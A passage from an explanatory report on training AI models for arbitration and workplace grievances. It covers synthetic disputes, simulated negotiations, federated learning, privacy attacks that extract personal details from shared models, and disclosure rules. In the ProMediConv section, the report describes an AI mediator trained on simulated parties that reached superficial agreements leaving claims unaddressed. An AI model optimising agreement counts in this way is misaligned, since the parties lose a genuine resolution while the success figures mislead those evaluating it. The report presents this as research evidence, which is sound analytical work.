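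Courts can also refuse to uphold an individual award. The New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards, covers awards "made by arbitrators". Richman and Sabbath cite France and the United Arab Emirates as requiring by law that arbitrators be human. A human signature probably satisfies such rules formally, but it is less clear how much work the signer has to do.

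In 2026, a Canadian decision set aside a winning party's award because of overreliance on AI. The ruling, which Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes as apparently novel, doesn't bind American courts. Law360 asks how much reliance is too much, and how anyone could detect it if the award contains no obvious errors such as invented citations.

The second question would be especially hard to answer about the AI Arbitrator. A roofer who suspected that the arbitrator had simply signed the draft would want to compare it with the award, but the parties never see the draft. Under the rules, they also agree not to call the arbitrator or the Association's staff as witnesses. J. Laurens Wilkes and two colleagues, in the same collection as Er, suggest that complex cases may call for disclosing the draft, or at least how far the arbitrator relied on it. The Association could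 also give both sides the draft in simple cases, once the award is final.

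## Can synthetic disputes fill the gap?

Few developers have an archive like the American Arbitration Association's, but those without one can still train on made-up disputes. These are a form of *synthetic data*, which is training text that comes from a model or a simulation instead of real events. Synthetic data is cheap, and a developer can generate as many harassment grievances or roofing quarrels as the training needs. But invented disputes may not teach a model anything about the real ones that outsiders never see.

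### Four ways to make a dispute

A language model can invent cases from published statutes. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), a Chinese system for predicting judgments picks several statutory articles at random and has GPT-4o write a case around them, with the facts, the claim and the defence but no judgment. GPT-4o then discards cases that are too simple or odd, and three law students check for errors. Because the choice is random, a rarely used article is as likely to get a case as a common one. According to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), other developers start from public sources such as existing datasets, case documents, exams, and websites for legal consultation and legal questions.

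People or models can also act out a dispute. For *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,061 people from over 75 countries to argue online about a basketball jersey. In the scenario, the buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew and thinks the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a hostile review of the other. Before they started, participants divided 100 points among a refund, the two reviews and an apology, and they earned a bonus based on the points they achieved. Researchers can therefore see what both sides privately wanted, which a real settlement agreement rarely shows.

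In other simulations, models play every part. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 330 real civil disputes that China's Supreme People's Court had published without the mediation, to protect privacy. Models playing the parties and the mediator simulated the missing mediations more than 14,000 times in all.

An institution that has closed files can use a model to write synthetic versions of them under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one record. A number called the privacy budget sets how strict the limit is. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to these techniques, an institution with enough files and computing power usually gets the best text by fine-tuning a model on the files with privacy protection and then having it write new ones. *Differentially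 Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) describes two less demanding options. A model can paraphrase each file while the software adds randomness to its choice of words, or it can write candidates without seeing the files, and the software then privately selects the candidates most similar to the real files.

Finally, a developer can reweight generated cases to match known totals. If 40% of the generated disputes settle and the true figure is 61%, each settled case should count as 0.61 / 0.40 ≈ 1.5 cases and each of the others as 0.39 / 0.60 = 0.65. *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal* (Kuo, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used a small sample of real text, rather than a known total, to decide how much each generated example should count. This improved small models that sort text into categories, though none of the tests involved disputes.

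### What a generator cannot know

In the two imaginary worlds described earlier, workers' win rates differ but the published cases are identical. A generator trained on the published cases would therefore produce the same synthetic versions of the unpublished disputes in both worlds. The workers' win rate in those synthetic disputes would be wrong for at least one world.

The general rule is called the data processing inequality. Let H be the outcomes of the hidden disputes, D the public material and G the generated cases. The *mutual information* I(H; D) measures how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about H. If G comes only from D and random choices, then

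I(H; G) ≤ I(H; D).

Rewriting public material can lose information about the hidden outcomes but cannot add any. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use this rule to explain why synthetic data sometimes works and sometimes fails. It can work when something from outside, S, also shapes the output. The limit then becomes

I(H; G) ≤ I(H; D) + I(H; S | D),

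where the last term is what S reveals about the hidden outcomes beyond what D already revealed. If the two worlds seem equally likely, the published cases provide zero bits of information about which is real. An official count of all outcomes would provide one bit, which is enough to settle the question.

D also includes anything else a language model has read, such as reports that most claims settle, so a generator can use it. The limit applies to information, not skill. A model may have read a statute without learning to apply it, and practice on invented cases could help it learn.

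### Three ways around the limit

Experts are one source of outside information. A conciliator who has settled hundreds of dismissal claims could read a batch of generated settlements and reject the unrealistic ones. Her choices would add information from confidential cases without disclosing any of them. But she would need to judge how common each outcome is as well as whether it could happen. The law students who checked a sample of 500 cases for *ASP2LJ* rated nearly all of them correct and realistic, but a collection of realistic cases can still contain far too many wins.

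Published totals provide frequencies, but many different synthetic datasets can match them. Suppose that 60 of 100 disputes settle, and that half of the 100 claims are strong. A generator could match those totals by having 45 strong claims and 15 weak ones settle, or 15 strong and 45 weak. A model trained on the first dataset would learn that 90% of strong claims settle, while a model trained on the second would learn that 30% do.

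Synthetic disputes are most informative when they are generated from closed files, but they contain less information than their number might suggest. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that a synthetic sample can't contain more statistical information about the population than the real sample behind it. If an employer turned 200 grievance files into 10,000 synthetic ones, an analyst who treated the synthetic files as real would calculate a margin of error of about 1 percentage point on a win rate near 50%, when the 200 original files support a margin of about 7 points. Anyone using such a dataset therefore needs to know how many real files went into it.

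Privacy takes away some of the detail too. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) explains that a dataset which answers too many questions about its source accurately will inevitably expose individuals. For example, if ten settlements average £9,000, and the nine outside the Leeds warehouse average £8,000, then the Leeds settlement must have been

10 × £9,000 − 9 × £8,000 = £18,000.

Differential privacy adds noise to the answers to hide details that occur in only one file. It works well for patterns found in hundreds of files, but unusual grievances are likely to be distorted or lost.

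### Results on real legal material

The best evidence that invented material can teach legal skill comes from Germany. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on questions and answers that other models had written from German statutes. In the simple version, GPT-4 wrote the questions in one step. A typical question might be which provision governs the inheritance of possession, with section 857 of the civil code as the answer.

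The graded version had four levels of difficulty, from the meaning of a clause to problems that involve several sections. In one question on the same provision, a tenant dies while the heir is away, and an acquaintance takes valuables from the locked flat and argues that the heir doesn't possess them yet. A second model removed about a quarter of the 31,777 graded questions because they were repetitive or unanswerable, or because their answers were unsupported.

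The table shows the percentage of open-ended questions that each model answered correctly, according to GPT-4.1. The real documents included court decisions and legal opinions from the web.

| | LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 3 (12B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions on real legal documents** | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 43.0 | 38.7 |
| Simple synthetic questions | 35.4 | 41.8 |
| Graded and filtered questions | 55.4 | 54.5 |
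| **Questions on the civil code** | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 39.2 | 36.8 |
| Simple synthetic questions | 37.6 | 46.6 |
| Graded and filtered questions | 59.2 | 76.4 |

The simple questions made LLaMA worse, while the graded ones helped both models. The grading and filtering were applied together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The statute or document contained the answer to every question, and none was about how an unpublished dispute would end.

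*ASP2LJ* comes closer to that, because its tests included predicting the decisions in real Chinese cases. On 120 rare cases, the finished system found 11.9% of the relevant statutory articles, compared with 4.1% for the small model it was built on and 11.5% for GPT-4. It also scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on naming the criminal charge, 0.850 against 0.835. It did much worse on the length of prison terms, scoring 0.161 against GPT-4's 0.439.

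This is roughly what we would expect from the information limit. The invented cases came from statutes and had no judgments, so a model could learn from them which law applies but not how long judges send people to prison. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the invented cases, because the system also staged arguments between simulated lawyers and searched a database of real decisions, which should have helped with sentencing. The models are also old, and a current model might do far better on every measure.

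### Do simulated people quarrel like real ones?

The jersey dispute allows a direct test because models can act out the same argument as people. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, ran it 250 times with each of four models, giving them personalities and priorities in the same proportions as the human participants. The simulated disputes still ended differently from the human ones. Someone walked away at the end of 13% of the 248 human conversations used for comparison, compared with 0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18% for GPT-4.1-mini, 22% for GPT-4.1 and 53% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

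Reweighting could bring Gemini's rate down to 13%, but it couldn't raise Claude's, because there were no walk-aways to count more heavily. It also wouldn't change what the characters say. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), by Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, people relied most on stating facts, while the models made more proposals and concessions. More agreeable models also got worse deals, but among people, no personality trait significantly predicted the quality of their deals. A model trained on these simulations could therefore learn that being agreeable leads to worse deals, a pattern the human conversations don't support. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more convincing.

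Human role-play avoids part of the information limit because it adds how real people behave when someone calls them a liar, which was not in the public text. But the participants are playing a part, for a bonus of at most $3, with a stranger they will never meet again, whereas the supervisor in Leeds has to work with her manager on Monday. Hale and colleagues warn against generalising from a single artificial dispute.

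Legal experts compared 20 of the Chinese simulations with versions that legal experts had written from the same case descriptions, because the real mediation records were not available. They compared them on 18 points, such as the mediator's fairness and the clarity of the claims, and on 16 of the 18 the most common verdict was a tie. Chen and colleagues treat this as evidence that the simulations are reliable, but it shows only that models can write a mediation about as plausible as an expert's guess, and both could be wrong about what happened.

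The outcomes also depended heavily on the instructions. With no assigned strategy, 82% of the simulated mediations succeeded, meaning that every party accepted the final proposal. The rate fell to 11% when all the parties were instructed to compete and rose to 99% when all were instructed to collaborate. Such simulations are useful for studying how strategies interact, but they can't show how often real mediations succeed, because the researcher can get almost any rate by choosing the strategies.

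### Training a mediator on simulated parties

For *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 972 Chinese mediations from 15 published books and used software to turn them into simulated dialogues, requiring it to keep to the recorded facts and law. The disputes are real, but they are still public proxies for private ones, and the books' compilers may well have preferred mediations that went smoothly.

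The researchers fine-tuned a small AI mediator on the dialogues, then trained it further with simulated parties, rewarding it when another model rated the dispute as close to resolution. They also tested it on simulated parties, measuring its success rate and how far each party's attitude moved on a four-step scale.

| | Disputes resolved | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 0.80 steps |
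| After fine-tuning on the dialogues | 77% | 0.97 steps |
| After practice with simulated parties | 91% | 0.99 steps |

Practice raised the success rate by 14 percentage points but hardly changed the parties' attitudes. Wei and colleagues found that AI mediators sometimes reached superficial agreements that left some of the parties' claims unaddressed. Real parties might refuse such a deal or return later with the same complaint. The 91% is therefore weak evidence about how the mediator would do with people.

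In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI mediators on people. In their version of the jersey dispute, 164 people played the seller against an AI buyer, with a GPT-5 mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. There was only marginal evidence that it also led to better deals. A general model did this without special training on private disputes, which is a reason not to exaggerate what the missing files would add. But a professional mediator would have been a tougher comparison, and both kinds of mediator could see the priorities each side had entered.

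The experiment also shows that matching averages can leave out buyers whose priorities differ from the average. Every AI buyer had the average priorities of earlier human buyers, with 57 of 100 points on the refund and 13 on an apology. This is a sensible simplification for an experiment, but it would make misleading training data because no buyer mainly wants an apology.

### When models learn from their own output

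Rare cases are also the first to disappear when models train on text from other models, a problem called *model collapse*. If one grievance in 1,000 concerns an assistance dog, a generated set of 500 has a 0.999^500 ≈ 61% chance of containing none. A model trained only on a set with none would have no example to reproduce in the next model's training data.

Li and colleagues cite later research showing that the damage is worst when synthetic text gradually replaces real text, and that keeping real data in the mix at each round limits it. For disputes, keeping real data helps preserve the variety already in it, but adding more tribunal judgments would not supply the missing settlements.

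Standards can drift in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether chatbot answers met criteria it had to infer, then repeatedly retrained it on its own judgements. The answers stayed the same, but the model became stricter each time until it rejected nearly everything. An employer that trained a model on grievance decisions the model had drafted could run a similar risk unless people checked the decisions against a fixed standard.

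### What synthetic cases can teach, and who decides

Synthetic disputes are most promising for teaching lessons that don't depend on hidden facts, such as how real grievances end. To stop a model from favouring whoever tells the story, a developer could generate 1,000 workplace disputes and write each one from both sides, as in the retelling test. The correct answer would be the same in both versions, and the worker would be in the right in half of the disputes. The data would then contain no link between telling the story and being right.

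A developer can teach a stated principle in the same way. To teach that an employer can act on an unproven complaint, for example, the developer could generate hundreds of cases in which managers do so. There is some reason to expect this to work, since training on invented documents about well-behaved AI made models choose harmful actions less often. The outside information here is the developer's view about what should happen.

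That gives the developer, or whoever wrote the handbook the developer used, a lot of influence over the model's values. The AI mediator in *ProMediConv* chooses from 11 types of move, most of them from official Chinese manuals for mediators. One is enlisting a party's friends to help. Another is being deliberately vague, as when a mediator tells a young couple that there is no need to dwell on who is right or wrong. That may be good advice for the couple, but a worker who has reported harassment may want that question answered.

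Choosing a measure of success also involves a value judgement. When Chen and colleagues told all the simulated parties to put the other side's interests first, the success rate rose from 82% to 97%, but average satisfaction fell slightly, from 54.8 to 53.4 out of 100. A developer who rewarded a mediator only for agreements could end up teaching it to find the person most willing to give in.

One advantage of synthetic cases over a confidential archive is that the developer can publish the whole collection, along with the instructions that produced it, if no private file went into it. A trade union could then count how often the worker is in the right, read the settlements the developer considers good, and object before anyone uses the model.

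## Can models learn from confidential files that never leave their owners?

A developer can also use real confidential files without collecting them. In federated learning, several institutions train one model together while each keeps its records on its own computers. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the idea for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. People's messages would help a keyboard predict the next word, but many are too private to upload. Arbitral institutions, law firms and employers have similar reasons to keep their files in-house.

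### How federated averaging works

The basic method, called federated averaging, runs in rounds. A central server sends each institution a copy of the current model, and the institution trains that copy on its own records. Training changes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The institution sends back the changed parameters but no files. The server averages the parameters from all the institutions and sends out the resulting model to start the next round.

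Copies trained on more records count for more in the average. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the copies from three institutions with n₁, n₂ and n₃ records, and n is the total number of records, the new model is

w = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + (n₃/n) w₃.

All the copies have to start from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network different examples. Averaging the parameters of two networks that had started from different random values produced a very poor model. When both had started from the same values, the averaged model did much better on the full data than either network alone.

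Suppose three arbitral institutions have 1,500, 300 and 200 awards. Their weights are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. To see the effect, imagine a model with only one parameter, the sum it proposes for a certain building defect. If the institutions' own awards for that defect average $9,000, $12,000 and $14,000, the shared model proposes

0.75 × $9,000 + 0.15 × $12,000 + 0.10 × $14,000 = $9,950.

The largest institution mostly determines the standard. Pooling all 2,000 awards would give the same figure, so the averaging itself adds no bias in this simple case. Equal weights would give about $11,667, but each award from the smallest institution would then count 7.5 times as much as one from the largest. Weighting by number of awards isn't neutral either. An institution may have the most awards because it has the most customers, which doesn't make its awards the fairest or the most typical.

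In *FedJudge*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023) show something similar in a real language model. They divided Chinese legal data among three simulated institutions: a court with 47,303 examples of judges' reasoning, an advice service with 13,000 answers to the public's questions, and a third institution with 6,000 reasoning exercises. Their weights were therefore about 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer.

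| Training data | Judges' reasoning | Legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.3 | 14.8 |
| Court only | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Advice service only | 3.8 | 16.3 |
| All three, pooled | 55.3 | 15.6 |
| All three, federated | 59.1 | 12.7 |

The federated model performed much like the one trained only on the court's data. It was good at judges' reasoning but had a lower BLEU score than the original model on legal advice. BLEU is a crude measure, and some other measures of the advice rose slightly. A version adapted to the advice service's own data recovered to a BLEU score of about 15, so a small institution can limit the damage by keeping its own variant of the shared model.

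### How much accuracy is lost on legal text

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared federated training with training on pooled data for five legal tasks in *FEDLEGAL*. They used public judgments from Chinese courts, replacing personal details with invented ones. They split the data by real divisions, such as the court's city, and fine-tuned a fairly small language model. Higher scores in the table are better, but the rows use different measures.

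| Task | One participant alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of case | 61.5 | 81.6 | 86.7 |
| The same, with every type counting equally | 8.3 | 19.3 | 39.9 |
| Predict the length of a prison term | 52.7 | 65.0 | 75.7 |
| Find key facts, such as the sum stolen | 67.6 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Link related facts | 62.8 | 82.6 | 90.0 |
| Classify the parties' arguments | 16.2 | 35.5 | 79.6 |

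Federated training beat training alone on every task, and it nearly matched pooling at finding key facts. It fell much further behind pooling on rare types of case. At naming the type of case, the federated model scored only 5 points below the pooled one, but when rare types counted as much as common ones, its score was less than half the pooled model's. The second comparison matters more here because rare disputes are a large part of the reason for wanting private files.

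The worst result was on classifying arguments, where each participant had a different type of case. When tested on their own type of case, participants scored 60.4 by training alone and 45.9 with the shared model. A method that gives each participant a personal version of the model scored 66.2. An institution that handles roofing disputes and an employer that handles harassment complaints might also gain little from a single average model.

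Participants with few records gain the most from federated training. When Zhang and colleagues used only a tenth of the data for identifying case types, a participant training alone scored 44.4 on its own cases, while the federated model scored 72.4. With the full data, training alone scored slightly higher.

Studies that divide data artificially may overestimate how well federated models perform. When identifying case types, the models scored between 33.6 and 38.3 on data that researchers split by a standard formula, but 19.3 on data divided as it really was between courts. These scores give every case type equal weight.

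Newer work in other fields also gives mixed results. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) reports accuracy losses of about 1 to 10 percentage points on five datasets, including credit records and sonar signals. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) found accuracy comparable to central training, and occasionally better. Zhang and colleagues found that shrinking their model made the federated results much worse, so a large current model might lose less than theirs did.

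### What the updates and the finished model reveal

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) calls federated learning promising because the raw data stay where they are. But the changes to the model that each institution sends back depend on its files, and someone who sees those changes can sometimes work out what the files contained.

The leak is easiest to see in a simple model with one parameter for each word. Training changes only the parameters for words in the file, so the server can tell which words the file contains. In larger models, an attacker can start with random text, calculate how training on it would change the model, and adjust the text until that change matches the one the institution sent.

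Zhang and colleagues tried this on 80 invented examples containing personal details. One sentence gave a plaintiff's name, sex, age and address. The attack recovered all 21 pieces of it after 7,000 steps, though in scrambled order. Attacks worked less well when the institution trained on more records at a time. Cryptography can also let the server see only the sum of all the updates, but it doesn't protect the finished model, which every participant receives.

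*Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one participant can extract another's data from a shared model. Five simulated institutions fine-tuned the model on Chinese legal text. The spying participant took the short passages that came before personal details in its own files, such as the words leading up to an address. It then had the model continue each of 71,006 passages 15 times. The continuations contained 23% of the 8,870 personal details that appeared only in another institution's files. With about 3 million passages and some extra training, the figure reached 56.6%.

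Both figures probably overstate what the federated training leaked. When Hu and colleagues replaced the labelled personal details with asterisks before training, so that the model couldn't learn them from the files, the 23% figure fell only from 22.9% to 22.7%. The labels may have missed some details, but the original model had probably also read many of the judgments, which were public. In another comparison, the original model could already produce 1,801 of the 2,483 details recovered after federated training. Common names and birthdays would also turn up by chance in more than a million attempts.

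Hu and colleagues also tested two models that had not been pretrained on Chinese legal documents, and recovered 23% and 26% of the details after one round of federated training. This is better evidence of leakage, although guessing could explain some of it too. Real grievance files, unlike the test data, were never public, so any detail a model reproduced from them would be more likely to come from federated training.

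Removing names wouldn't fully protect the supervisor in Leeds either. A sentence that mentioned the warehouse, her illness and the promotion would identify her to any colleague.

### Putting a limit on each record's influence

Differential privacy can limit what a trained model reveals, as it can for synthetic text. At each training step, the software calculates separately how each record would change the model. It shrinks any change above a fixed size (*clipping*) so that no record can have an unusually large influence. It sums the changes, adds enough random noise to obscure any one record's contribution, and updates the model.

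With the privacy budget written as ε (epsilon), the basic guarantee is that for any possible result,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the Leeds file was in the training data. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

certain that it was.

| Privacy budget ε | Greatest possible certainty |
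|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attackers usually fall well short of them. An ε of 8 can still make an attack harder in practice, but its formal guarantee is very weak. Practical methods also usually allow a tiny probability that the limit fails.

The guarantee weakens if one dispute is spread over several documents. The supervisor's file might contain her letter, three sets of interview notes, the promotion scores, the decision, her appeal and the appeal decision. If the software treats these eight documents as separate records, each with an ε of 1, the budget for the whole dispute can be as high as 8. The attacker could then be up to 99.97% certain, rather than 73%.

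The employer can avoid this by treating the whole file as one record and clipping its combined influence. That is harder if her solicitor's firm also joins the training with copies of the same letters, because neither organisation could count the two sets as one dispute without comparing confidential files.

Protecting individual records also doesn't hide what hundreds of them have in common. If an employer nearly always settles a certain kind of claim for £8,000, the model can learn that figure without revealing anything about any one worker. The employer may regard the figure as the most sensitive fact in the archive.

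Noise also reduces accuracy, and the loss can be larger in federated training. A trusted server could add noise once, to the total. If three institutions don't trust the server, each can add its own noise before sending anything, as hospitals do in *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (2026). If each adds as much as the server would have, the total noise is √3 ≈ 1.7 times as large.

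*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) gives an extreme example from a model that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. With an ε of 3, the model was right 76.1% of the time after central training and 45.4% after federated training. An improved method raised the federated result by 11 points. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* also reports marked losses of accuracy at strict privacy budgets, but adapting the amount of noise recovered 5 to 7 points. None of these three studies tested legal disputes, so the loss of accuracy for grievance files or awards could be quite different.

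### Enclaves and separate modules

Institutions could avoid averaging by using a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Each institution would check which program was running in the enclave, then send its encrypted files. The program would train one model on all the files together and release only that model.

Training inside a secure enclave should produce a model as accurate as one trained on pooled files, but the files do leave their owners, who have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the training program. Security researchers have broken several enclave designs. The finished model can also leak as much of its training data as any other model, unless the program uses differential privacy.

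*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) leaves the files with their owners and combines separately trained parts instead of averaging whole models. Each owner starts with the same public model and adds a module, which it trains on its own data while the public part stays fixed. Because every module is trained to work with the same public part, the modules can also work with one another. A component called a router then selects which modules to use for each piece of text.

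In a test with public data and three simulated private collections, the combined model averaged 47.8 across a range of tasks, while the public model alone averaged 36.9. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. The private collections contained mathematics, code and educational text, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on disputes.

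An owner can withdraw all its dispute records from the model, without retraining, by having its module removed. When Shi and colleagues removed a module trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. Removing a single worker's file would still require retraining the employer's module.

An auditor could also test the model on the same grievance with and without one employer's module. If the advice became much harsher with the module present, the auditor would know to examine that module. Tracing a bias to one participant is much harder after many rounds of federated averaging.

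The modules can still leak text they were trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether they could reproduce what followed. A model trained on the documents reproduced 1.6% of them almost exactly, the combined model 0.7%, and a model that had never trained on them 0.1%. If awards leaked at the combined model's rate, about ten out of 1,500 would be recoverable. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data.

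The small amount of data may be the bigger obstacle. Each module in *FlexOlmo* was trained on 50 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models process. If an award averages 5,000 words, 1,500 awards contain roughly 10 million tokens, about 5,000 times fewer than each module used. An arbitral institution would probably need a much smaller module, and the results from *FlexOlmo* may not apply to a module that small.

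### Why the files might still be off limits

Training on a file is a new use of it, even if the file never leaves the building. Data protection law may therefore bar an employer from training a shared model on medical details that a worker supplied for her grievance. An arbitration agreement or a lawyer's duty of confidence could also prevent such training, depending on its wording.

Medical research provides a precedent. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) describes a European pilot whose participants exchanged only cryptographically protected model updates. These updates were still legally personal data because they were considered pseudonymised rather than anonymous. The participants therefore signed agreements like those for a clinical trial at several hospitals. Patients in many countries can also withdraw their consent, so a project needs a way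 to exclude their data from later analyses.

Owners may also prefer not to share what a model could learn from their files, since a firm that competes on its data has little reason to improve a model its rivals can use. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age* (2026) describes large firms that treat their internal data as a competitive advantage. One of them, Goodwin, plans to spend about $25 million a year on buying and developing its own AI, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Goodwin's *In the Press* (2026).

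If only some owners join, the training data also have a new selection bias, because the employers that volunteer may be the ones that handle grievances best.

Owners may code their records differently. One employer might code settled grievances as "closed" and another as "rejected". Someone with both sets of files would soon notice, but in federated training nobody sees both. The model would learn that identical complaints have different outcomes.

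In a federation, nobody can read through the combined data. Spangher and colleagues had to read cases by hand to discover that their software had invented facts. Each owner in a federation would have to find such errors itself, and an employer might not look hard for errors in its favour. It could also leave out the cases it handled worst. Zhang and colleagues did not test deliberate sabotage because they thought official courts were unlikely to attempt it. That assumption is less safe for employers, who are parties to the disputes in their files.

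As a partial remedy, every owner can run the same checks and share only the combined totals. *Secure multiparty computation* lets them do this without revealing their individual figures. Suppose three employers upheld 120, 45 and 30 grievances. The first splits 120 into three random numbers that add up to it, such as 310, −75 and −115, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The other two do the same with their figures. Each employer then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The announced sums add up to 195, the correct total, but no employer has learned another's figure.

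The European medical pilot used this technique for a statistical analysis. For disputes, it could produce some of the figures needed to reweight published cases, such as how many complaints settle and how many workers have lawyers. It would be simpler than training a language model and would reveal much less. The totals would still cover only the employers that took part, and would mean little unless those employers all counted grievances the same way.

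### Whether anyone does this with disputes

No arbitral institution or group of law firms appears to have announced a model trained in this way. Groups of employers are harder to rule out, because companies seldom describe how they train internal HR tools. The AAA's AI Arbitrator, which the law firm Faegre Drinker ranks among the most advanced uses of AI in dispute resolution, learned from one institution's own cases.

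Technology is not the main barrier. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes federated fine-tuning across four supercomputers, and cites a June 2026 talk on training a language model across American nuclear security laboratories. So organisations with much stricter secrecy rules than a typical HR department are already working on this kind of training. But those laboratories belong to the same government and don't compete for clients.

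Public employers may be the most realistic starting point for dispute files. A group of hospitals or local councils could agree on one grievance form and one set of outcome codes, and would lose little by helping one another. They would still need a lawful basis for using the files. Their model would learn mostly about public-sector workplaces, and might give poor advice to someone in a private company's warehouse.

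## Which disclosure rules would help?

A disclosure rule is a law or institutional rule that requires someone to publish or share information about private disputes. Federated learning works only if the owners of the files agree to join, but a disclosure rule can also apply to owners who would refuse. A rule that releases only results can correct a model's estimate of how often workers win, but the model can't learn how to judge a dispute without the facts and the reasons.

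### What existing rules release

California requires companies that administer consumer arbitrations to publish a report, at least every quarter, on each case from the previous five years (California Code of Civil Procedure, *Section 1281.96*, 2015). In practice, the reports also cover workers whose employer wrote the arbitration agreement. Each entry should name the business and the arbitrator and give the result, the sums claimed and awarded, and whether the consumer had a lawyer. Maryland, Maine and the District of Columbia also require some statistics, according to Resnik, Garlock and Wang's *Collective Preclusion and Inaccessible Arbitration* (2020). JAMS, a large arbitration provider, offers a single spreadsheet for California and the other states with such laws (JAMS, *Consumer Case Information*).

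The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers and runs the arbitration of their disputes with customers. Its rule *12904. Awards* makes every award in these disputes public, and anyone can search them for free in FINRA's *Arbitration Awards Online*.

Two sets of international rules also provide for publishing full awards. UNCITRAL's transparency rules apply to some claims by foreign investors against governments, and make the parties' written arguments public as well as the award. Since 2019, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which administers commercial arbitrations, has treated its awards as publishable after two years unless a party objects. A party can also ask for redactions, and if the parties have a confidentiality agreement, the ICC needs their specific consent to publish.

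| Rule | What the public can read | What a model could learn | How well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Section 1281.96 and similar state laws | One row of data per case | Results and a few facts, no reasons | Many providers publish nothing |
| FINRA's rule on awards | Every award | Results and the claims, but often no reasons | FINRA publishes the awards itself |
| UNCITRAL's transparency rules | Written arguments and awards | Facts and reasons | Automatic only under treaties made since April 2014 |
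| ICC's publication policy | Awards, sometimes redacted | Facts and reasons | Either side can object |
| Britain's Employment Tribunal register | Judgments | Results, plus facts and reasons if the judge wrote them down | Tribunals publish the judgments, but many reasons stay oral |

The UNCITRAL rules release the most useful material, which is the arguments the parties wrote before the decision. A model could learn from these without the hints about the outcome that judgments contain. But the disputes are about mining licences and electricity tariffs, and none of the five rules covers internal HR rulings.

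### What statistics alone achieved

Before California's law, researchers had to rely largely on cases that arbitration providers chose to show them, and early studies found that employees won 65–75% of cases. Colvin, in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011), used the nationwide reports that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) filed under the law. Of 3,945 employment arbitrations between 2003 and 2007, 1,213 ended in an award, and employees won 260 of those, or 21.4%. Colvin counted any award of money, however small, as a win.

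A model trained only on the early studies would have overestimated employees' chances by a factor of three or more. Selective sampling explains only part of the difference, because the early studies also included executives who had negotiated their own contracts and tended to do better.

The statistics can't show whether a 21.4% employee win rate is too low, because they leave out the legal basis of each claim and the arbitrator's decision. Employees won 36% of federal discrimination trials in a study that Colvin cites, but the claims that reach arbitration may be weaker, and 59% of Colvin's cases settled.

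The reports name the employer and the arbitrator, so Colvin could check whether employees did worse against employers with more than one case in the data.

| Employer and arbitrator | Employee win rate |
|---|---|
| Employer with one case | 31.6% |
| Employer with several cases, arbitrator heard only one of them | 18.6% |
| Employer with several cases, arbitrator heard more than one of them | 12.0% |

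Colvin lists six possible reasons why employers with many cases do better in arbitration. They may have more resources, know the process better, treat their staff more fairly, or settle good complaints internally before anyone files for arbitration. These four would help an employer whichever arbitrator heard the case. The other two are that arbitrators may favour employers likely to hire them again, and that experienced employers may choose sympathetic arbitrators. Only these two would explain why employees did worst when the same arbitrator heard several of an employer's cases.

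If employers settle strong complaints internally, their win rate is high partly because it leaves out the complaints in the missing HR files. A model that learned from the win rate alone would then wrongly infer that complaints against large employers are usually weak.

### What later studies found about repeat employers

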